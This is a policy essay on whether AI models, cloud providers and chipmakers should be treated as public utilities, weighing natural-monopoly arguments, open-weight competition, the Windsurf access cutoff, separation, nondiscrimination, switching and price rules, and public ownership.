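Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argue that the potential market for foundation models is the whole economy, because one model can do many jobs. They cite an estimate that up to 49% of American workers could eventually have at least half their tasks exposed to language models. Goldstein and Salib report that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026.

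These numbers show that AI is useful to a great many people, but not that it is essential. A worker whose task is "exposed" could do it faster with AI but can still do it without, whereas a factory stops without electricity. For most people who use ChatGPT, losing it for a day is more like losing a search engine than losing power, although electric light also began as a luxury.

The premise is stronger for businesses that build on someone else's model. Vipra and Korinek warn that if the developer withdrew access, every company that relied on the model could become unviable at once. This would be less serious if those companies could move to another model.

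### Can competition discipline the suppliers?

Vipra and Korinek and Narechania and Sitaraman both start from the cost of training. Suppose that training a model costs $1 billion, and that customers want a billion units of output, each of which costs $1 to serve. One company can supply them all for $2 billion, or $2 a unit. If two companies each train a model and split the customers, they spend $3 billion between them, or $3 a unit. Economists call such costs subadditive:

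C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

Formally, an industry is a natural monopoly if C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where C is the cost of producing a given quantity and Q₁ and Q₂ are two companies' shares of the output. Vipra and Korinek accepted that a single producer would then be most efficient, but would also have substantial market power. They expected a tendency toward natural monopoly only among the most capable models, with intense competition among less capable ones, and suggested that leading developers might need regulation similar to a utility's.

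A second company wastes proportionally less in a larger market. If customers wanted ten billion units, one company would spend $11 billion and two would spend $12 billion, only 9% more. Goldstein and Salib think the AI market is closer to this example. They put the cost of training GPT-5 at perhaps $1 billion and the cost of serving ChatGPT's users at around $5 billion, against revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. On those figures, a duplicate model would raise total costs by about 17%.

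Their training figure is probably too low for this purpose. Developers also pay for research and failed experiments, and they face these fixed costs repeatedly because they have to replace each model within months. Goldstein and Salib themselves attribute the companies' losses mainly to spending on research, development and growth. If those costs came to $5 billion a year, a second company would raise the total from $10 billion to $15 billion, the same 50% increase as in the first example. Goldstein and Salib also observe that a factory with high fixed costs eventually fills up, and a second firm may then be able to build the next one more cheaply. That applies to data centers better than to models, since a developer can copy a trained model onto more chips without training it again.

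The example also treats all models as the same product. Some people prefer Claude's manner to ChatGPT's, or find one better at code and the other at mathematics, and many pay for both. In the example, a second model adds $1 billion to total costs. If it serves half of the billion units, it is worth the added cost as long as its customers value each unit at least $2 more than a unit from its rival.

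The example also assumes that a lead lasts. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. At that rate, a competitor who waits two years could match the $1 billion model for $125 million. They compare this to a nineteenth-century railroad whose rivals saw the cost of laying track halve every eight months. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a better model for just over $5 million, although that figure excluded the cost of the research behind the model.

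Developers who publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, shorten the lead further, because any company with enough computing power can then sell access. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights were published on November 4, 2026. By December 3 the gap had grown to 93 days, because it grows daily until someone releases a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

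Other measures put open models further behind. The research group Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Public scores may therefore understate the lag. *What comes next with open models*, from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, puts the usual lag at six to 18 months.

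Even the longest of these is short compared with the life of an electricity franchise. Goldstein and Salib write that a developer can charge monopoly prices only for tasks that no open-weight model can do yet. It therefore has little power over a customer who wants letters translated, but a bank looking for flaws in its software before criminals find them might pay a lot for a three-month lead.

Prices are harder to interpret. In 2025, OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for its o3 model, then $1.25 for GPT-5, its more capable successor, that August. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists a price of $2 for both Kimi and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol in October 2026, and $4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The newer models do much more for the money, but the price of a token from a leading model has not kept falling. Moonshot, Kimi's developer, did not undercut GPT-6.1 Sol, though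 other companies can now host Kimi and charge less.

This competition depends on developers continuing to publish weights, which nobody obliges them to do. Vipra and Korinek note that some use openness to draw customers to their other products. A company that stops benefiting from openness can keep its next model closed.

Network effects might also extend a lead. Narechania and Sitaraman describe a loop in which the most popular model collects the most data from its users, improves, and attracts still more users. Vipra and Korinek considered this effect minor in 2023. Goldstein and Salib think it matters even less now, because developers make most of their progress through reinforcement learning. In this method a model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct ones. It requires well-designed problems more than millions of conversations.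 Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) is more tentative and describes an area where closed developers could pull ahead, possibly by training directly on user feedback. So the premise that network effects extend a lead fails for most uses of models today, but a change in training methods could make it true.

### Is the industry stable enough for rules?

Narechania and Sitaraman argue that AI's products change quickly but its industrial structure does not. Chips and data centers will remain expensive, and companies that own several layers will still be tempted to favor their own products. They also think waiting is dangerous because, by the time regulators understand a technology, its owners may be powerful enough to block regulation, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. In their view, antitrust suits can't replace regulation because each one takes years and deals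 with only one company's conduct.

Goldstein and Salib reply that nobody can forecast AI well enough to regulate its price and quality. Because leading researchers disagree about which methods will work, Goldstein and Salib want many companies to make large bets, most of which will fail. Even if AI were a natural monopoly, they would do nothing for now, because they think the innovation from competition is worth more than the duplicated spending. They borrow a model from the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, in which innovation peaks when firms face enough competition to need new products but not so much that they cannot profit from them. They think AI may be near that point, with about four leaders earning high profits until followers soon compete them away. The description is plausible, but they infer it from the industry's fast progress and do not test whether more or less competition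 would have made that progress faster.

The record since 2024 supports the case against treating models as utilities and the case for treating computing power as one. In 2017 Google had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and looked like the obvious future monopolist, but OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. Narechania and Sitaraman expected Google, and Microsoft through its investment in OpenAI, to keep a large share of the model layer, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's ranking in December 2026. In the history of the computer utility, too, the part that looked like a natural monopoly changed fastest. In cloud computing, however, Amazon, Microsoft and Google had already built leading positions before ChatGPT existed.

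### Four cases

Cloud providers most resemble utilities because they sell a service that nearly every AI company needs and that is expensive to leave. Narechania and Sitaraman describe fees for moving data out, software that works with only one provider, and businesses that said even a 20% discount would not persuade them to switch. They also cite an estimate by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that the fifty largest public software companies could add about $100 billion to their market value by running their own data centers, yet most stay with their cloud providers. In 2023 Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, found "clear indications" that the market was not working well. Still, the market is an oligopoly in which three large companies compete for new customers, while existing customers find it hard to leave. The argument for regulation therefore rests more on switching costs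 than on natural monopoly.

A chip designer such as Nvidia has a larger share of its market, but it sells goods, which buyers can keep using, rent out or resell without its permission. Its biggest customers also now design their own chips. Nvidia's power comes from deciding who gets new chips when they are scarce. Vipra and Korinek report that it gave preferential access to CoreWeave, a young cloud company, to create more competition among its customers. TSMC similarly put Apple's orders ahead of others during a shortage. Utility law has long dealt with this kind of discrimination, although chip designers otherwise fit the test poorly.

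The case for treating a closed frontier model as a utility is weaker still. It is a service, and its developer can favor some customers over others, as OpenAI did when it gave early access to GPT-4 to selected partners, including the payments company Stripe, in which Altman had invested. But customers have several alternatives, and for simple uses switching is easy. Willison, for example, ran Kimi by entering a new web address, access key and model name in a tool that works with any service that copies OpenAI's interface. The case would become much stronger if the leader's advantage began to last. Vipra and Korinek suggest this could happen if models learn to improve themselves, because the companies that invest most at the start could then gain a durable lead.

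Open-weight models have the weakest case for being treated as utilities. Once a developer has published a model's weights, only the license lets it cut off a customer or stop other companies from offering the model at a lower price. Meta's license for Llama 3.1, for example, requires developers to get Meta's approval before using the model in applications with more than 700 million users. Hardware restricts use more than licenses do. Moonshot AI's download page for *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to half a byte each. A home computer's memory holds far less than that, so most users must pay someone with a data center to run the model.

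## What utility rules and public ownership would do to AI

Legislators could regulate the data centers that run AI models without regulating the models. As Sitaraman points out, utility law never applied the same set of rules to every industry, and each rule has to work for the business it covers.

### Separating the cloud from the models

The Hepburn Act of 1906 stopped American railroads from carrying most goods made by companies in which they had a stake. Without the rule, a railroad that owned a mine could have given its own shipments better service than a rival's. Narechania and Sitaraman would apply the same rule, called structural separation, to cloud computing. Under it, a company that rents out computing power could not also sell AI models that compete with its customers' models.

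In *How to Regulate the Cloud*, written for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research center that Sitaraman directs, Ramzanali (2025) drafted a bill that would bar companies that sell computing power and the basic tools for building software from also owning businesses that sell models, applications or finished software. Amazon, Microsoft and Google would have to divest their cloud businesses, which could not share staff or directors with their former parents. The ownership ban would be easy to check because regulators would only need to establish which businesses a company owns.

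Barnett (2026) objects in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* that partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers are probably an efficient division of labor, in which the cloud companies supply money and computers and the developers build models. In *Dark Clouds Ahead*, the American Action Forum likewise warns that aggressive regulation could sacrifice lower costs, and it prefers antitrust cases against specific bad practices.

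Much of this division of labor would survive a separation, because developers could still rent computers. They might lose billions of dollars in investment from the cloud companies. But the partnerships can hurt outsiders. The Federal Trade Commission found that one large cloud company had given a startup lower priority for leading chips in order to serve a developer it had partnered with, according to Ramzanali and Rajan's *AI Neutrality* (2026).

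The bill has a large gap, which Ramzanali acknowledges. It exempts data centers that a company builds only for itself, as Meta does. Google could therefore sell its cloud business, keep enough computers to train its Gemini models, and still have an advantage over developers who rent.

### Equal treatment and the Windsurf case

A separated cloud company could still favor some customers over others, and model developers could still compete with the startups that build on their models. Nondiscrimination rules address both problems, and Narechania and Sitaraman would consider them for cloud services and models, and for chips while they are scarce.

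Ramzanali and Rajan drafted a nondiscrimination rule for AI models. It would bar "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" in price, speed, access or reliability among "similarly situated" customers, including businesses the developer owns. Developers could still charge more for faster service if they offered it on fair terms.

Their main example is Windsurf, a startup whose coding tool ran by default on a version of Anthropic's Claude. By April 2025 Windsurf's revenue had reached $100 million a year, and OpenAI was in talks to buy it for $3 billion. Reports of a deal appeared in early May. Less than a month later, Anthropic told Windsurf that it would cut off the startup's access to Claude models within five days. A spokesperson said that Anthropic was prioritizing capacity for "sustainable partnerships". Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to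 OpenAI". Anthropic also sold a competing tool, Claude Code.

Ramzanali and Rajan conclude that their rule would have prevented the cutoff, but their draft makes this uncertain. Anthropic could argue that a company about to join its main rival is not "similarly situated" to an independent one. The draft lists customers with ties to the supplier but not those with ties to its competitors, so a court or an agency would have to decide. Anthropic's argument about capacity would be weaker, because the draft forbids a developer to favor its own businesses when computing power is short. Anthropic would probably have had to ration Claude Code as well.

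Some of Windsurf's users left, but the company survived. Its sale to OpenAI fell through, partly because of OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and by November Windsurf offered more than twenty models, including Anthropic's. A supplier can evidently hurt a customer within days, even if the customer has other models to use.

Market leadership also changes quickly. OpenAI had half of business spending on access to models at the end of 2023 but 27% in 2025, when Anthropic led with 40%. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that a company can do lasting damage during a short lead, a pattern they call "serial monopoly". *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) proposes a narrower duty that would apply only where evidence shows a company is a gatekeeper. That suits a market where most customers have alternatives, although a company's lead could end before an agency had gathered the evidence.

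Enforcement would be difficult under either version because it is hard to tell whether a rival's application is running slowly because the developer is throttling it or because the servers are busy. Narechania and Sitaraman note that regulators would have to audit companies or wait for complaints from customers who may be afraid to make them. They therefore consider nondiscrimination a second-best remedy when a company favors its own products. The European Union's Digital Markets Act bans such favoritism by large platforms, but the European Commission decided not to extend it to generative AI, according to *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026).

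### Making it easier to leave

Interoperability rules try to make it easier for customers to switch suppliers, rather than regulate how suppliers treat them. American telephone companies, for example, must let customers keep their numbers when they switch. For AI, Narechania and Sitaraman suggest a common interface, so that an application built on one company's model could easily use another's. Many model developers already copy OpenAI's interface, so the rule might achieve more in cloud computing than for AI models.

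The EU already regulates cloud switching through its Data Act. Customers can leave on no more than two months' notice, whatever minimum term their contract sets. This also applies to contracts signed before September 12, 2025, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The provider then has 30 days to support the move, or up to seven months if 30 days is technically unfeasible, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Providers may currently pass their own switching costs on to customers. From January 12, 2027, they may not charge for switching at all, including for moving the data out, writes Nordqvist (2026) in *EU cloud switching fees end in January*.

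Cloud providers can still charge a proportionate penalty when a customer ends a fixed-term contract early. They can also charge for data transfers when a customer uses two clouds side by side. The Dutch regulator's draft guidance on the rules runs to 52 pages and includes a 28-question contract checklist, according to Rijo (2026), in *Cloud providers lose switching fees in January 2027, ACM guidance says*.

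A customer can spend weeks or months rewriting its software to move to another cloud, and that work may cost more than the fees. Ramzanali would therefore require cloud services to exchange data continuously through open standards. A life science company could then keep its main systems on Amazon's cloud, train a model on cheaper chips at CoreWeave and run it on Google's cloud. But cloud companies compete partly by offering tools their rivals lack, and a common standard cannot cover a tool that only one company has. Ramzanali would have an agency choose which kinds of product to include, based on how popular they are and whether connecting them is technically feasible.

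The European rules may change before anyone can measure their effect. The European Commission proposed amending the Data Act in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. In late September 2026, Berjon was still advising negotiators on the package's data provisions in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*.

### Setting the price of a model

A company could comply with an open-access rule and still keep customers out by charging more than they can afford. Regulators have sometimes set utilities' prices to prevent this. Narechania and Sitaraman mention price regulation only briefly. The American formula for setting utility prices fits AI models badly.

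Suppose a developer spends $2 billion training a model, and a commission permits an 8% return. The commission must also decide how many years the model will last, because that determines the annual depreciation. The table leaves out operating costs, such as the electricity to run the model.

| Written off over | Depreciation | Return | First-year revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | $67 million | $160 million | $227 million |
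| 3 years | $667 million | $160 million | $827 million |
| 1 year | $2,000 million | $160 million | $2,160 million |

The permitted revenue varies almost tenfold depending on how long the commission assumes the model will be useful. Engineers can estimate a power station's working life from many similar stations, but a model's useful life depends on when a competitor releases a better one. If the commission chooses thirty years and the model is obsolete after one, $1.93 billion of the training cost remains in the rate base. Either customers of later models pay for it, or investors lose it and demand a return above 8% next time.

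The commission also has to forecast sales. If it expects customers to buy a quadrillion tokens in a year, it can recover $2,160 million by charging $2.16 per million tokens. If they buy twice as many, the developer collects an extra $2,160 million before the next hearing and keeps what remains after the cost of running the model for the extra tokens. Electricity commissions face the same problem, but demand for electricity rarely doubles in a year.

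Rate cases often take most of a year. In Raschka's comparison, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed one, so by the time a commission had set a price, customers might have a cheap substitute. Price regulation would then take effect after the period when the developer had the most power to overcharge.

Commissioners would also have to decide which research costs were prudent. Developers would avoid risky research if commissioners rejected the cost of failed experiments. But if commissioners approved all such costs, customers would pay for every failure, and developers would have little reason to prefer a clever training method to a bigger computer.

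A British-style price cap avoids some of this accounting, but the regulator must forecast how fast costs will fall. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard falls about 65% each year. A cap based on that rate might suit an old model but would make little sense for a new one that does more and costs more to train.

The formula would work better for data centers, whose buildings and power connections last for decades, though their chips do not. A milder option is to make companies publish their prices and offer those prices to everyone, as American railroads once had to. Ramzanali would go further for cloud services by banning free credits, as well as discounts for customers who commit to spending a certain amount. Publishing prices makes favoritism easier to see, but it doesn't stop a company from charging everyone too much.

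### A duty to serve and limits on dangerous models

Utilities must serve all paying customers, which could conflict with AI developers' practice of refusing some customers for safety reasons. In November 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model as two products. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Claude Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's announcement.

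Even a utility may lawfully refuse some customers. The draft statute by Ramzanali and Rajan would not require developers to serve companies controlled by foreign adversaries, or anyone whom the government has listed as a security risk. It is also meant to let them act against fraud, illegal activity and security threats. (The wording needs repair. It literally provides that developers don't have to protect against these things, when the aim is to let them do so.)

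These exceptions suit a customer whom the developer has reason to suspect. They do not clearly cover Mythos, which Anthropic withholds from anyone who has not qualified, including many people who would never misuse it. The phrase "similarly situated" provides a better defense, because a hospital laboratory and an anonymous buyer are not in the same position when they ask for a model that might help someone make a pathogen. Likewise, an electric company can refuse to connect a house with unsafe wiring, as long as it applies the same standard to every house.

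Utility law could therefore allow the restriction on Mythos if Anthropic published its criteria and applied them equally. The draft already requires developers to publish their policies on denying service. But a developer could use safety as a pretext for turning away competitors. If Anthropic cited safety when it rejected a security company that OpenAI owned, a regulator would need to know a lot about cyberattacks to judge whether the risk was real. Giving developers less discretion would make it harder for them to exclude competitors, but they might then have to sell dangerous capabilities to people they distrust. Identity checks would at least make it easier to apply the same criteria to everyone. Ramzanali would require cloud companies to verify their foreign customers, much as banks do.

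### Public computers and nationalized companies

A government that owned computers could offer access to them without telling private companies whom to serve. Narechania and Sitaraman propose a public option for cloud computing, which would compete with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They expect it to increase competition only marginally, but it could give researchers affordable computing power for work that doesn't interest companies. Universities, nonprofits and the government could also own such a service as a cooperative.

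Japan began building a public supercomputer for AI companies in 2023. American plans for a National AI Research Resource have been less clear about whether the government would run its own machines or buy computing time from commercial providers. Buying it would help researchers, but Narechania and Sitaraman warn that it could strengthen the companies a public option is supposed to challenge.

Sitaraman and Karun Parek surveyed public AI programs in nine countries in 2025 and identified four common approaches, according to the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. Each approach involves trade-offs among state capacity, dependence on companies, competition, national security and equity, Sitaraman writes in *Public Options*. The Accelerator's published plan for Congress if the AI investment boom collapses includes turning stranded data centers into a public cloud.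 The government might get the data centers cheaply, but it would still have to replace the chips as they aged.

A publicly owned AI model would need replacing even sooner. Glenn Lockwood, who works on AI infrastructure, complains in *A critique of the call for public AI* (2024) that position papers on the government's role in AI often rely on ideas that are six months out of date, "an eternity in the AI industry". A state developer that planned its spending a year or more ahead would probably struggle to match the leading companies. Its models could still be useful for research, or for public services that don't need the newest model.

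Nationalization would transfer existing AI companies to the state, as the journalist Spencer Ackerman called for in October 2026. When Britain nationalized electricity, it acquired power stations and wires that would work for decades under almost any competent staff. An AI developer's main assets are its current models, its computers and its employees. The models become outdated within months, and the state could not compel researchers to stay. OpenAI and Anthropic also depend on other companies for much of their computing power, so the state would partly be taking over rental contracts.

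A government that paid shareholders the full market price for an AI developer could lose much of what it had bought if important staff left and another company licensed the technology. After OpenAI's deal to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion collapsed, Google paid $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hire its chief executive and other important staff. Another startup, Cognition, then bought the rest for an undisclosed sum. A large part of Windsurf's value may therefore have gone with the license and the people.

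This matters less if the government's purpose is control. Ownership would let it decide whether to release a dangerous model at all, which a public option could not do. It would also give ministers new ways to interfere. British ministers pressed state industries to hold down prices and burn domestic coal, and future ministers might want to influence how a state-owned model answers questions about the government. Nationalizing cloud companies would give the state longer-lived assets, but most of their customers have nothing to do with AI.

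### Objections to the utility model as a whole

Cohen argues in *Public Utility for What?* (2026) that utility law focuses on access and neglects how companies design a service and what goes into it. A regulator can make electricity available to everyone at a fair price whether it comes from coal or sunlight. Pollution limits for power plants came from separate laws, such as the Clean Air Act.

For AI, Cohen is most concerned about training data. Developers train models partly on material from online platforms, which built their systems to track people and encourage particular kinds of content. She attributes some of the models' false statements and antisocial output to this data, and equal access to it would only spread the same flaws more evenly. She also warns that cheaper access to large data centers could make developers more dependent on methods that use enormous amounts of computing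 power and energy.

Cohen still supports wider access, so she is arguing for adding other kinds of law. Her contrast is a little too sharp, since American commissions have long had power over utilities' new capacity and Britain added carbon emissions to its energy regulator's duties in 2010. But neither example helps much in deciding what belongs in a training dataset.

Another difficulty is that AI is less tied to a territory than electricity. An electric company cannot move its wires out of a state whose commission sets a low price, but an AI developer can serve the same customers from a data center elsewhere. A national government can still regulate what companies sell to its residents, as the EU does with cloud services. Guaranteeing supply would be harder, because a developer that disliked the rules could withdraw its model from the market.

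The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in 2026 that utility control would entrench the state and slow innovation. This is a serious objection to price regulation, because a developer might wait months for approval to charge for a new model. It is a weaker objection to switching rules, which help new companies win customers from established ones. But switching rules also cost money to follow, and Ramzanali's bill would set no minimum size for the companies it covers. A new cloud provider would have to meet the same requirements as Amazon, with far fewer customers to spread the cost across.
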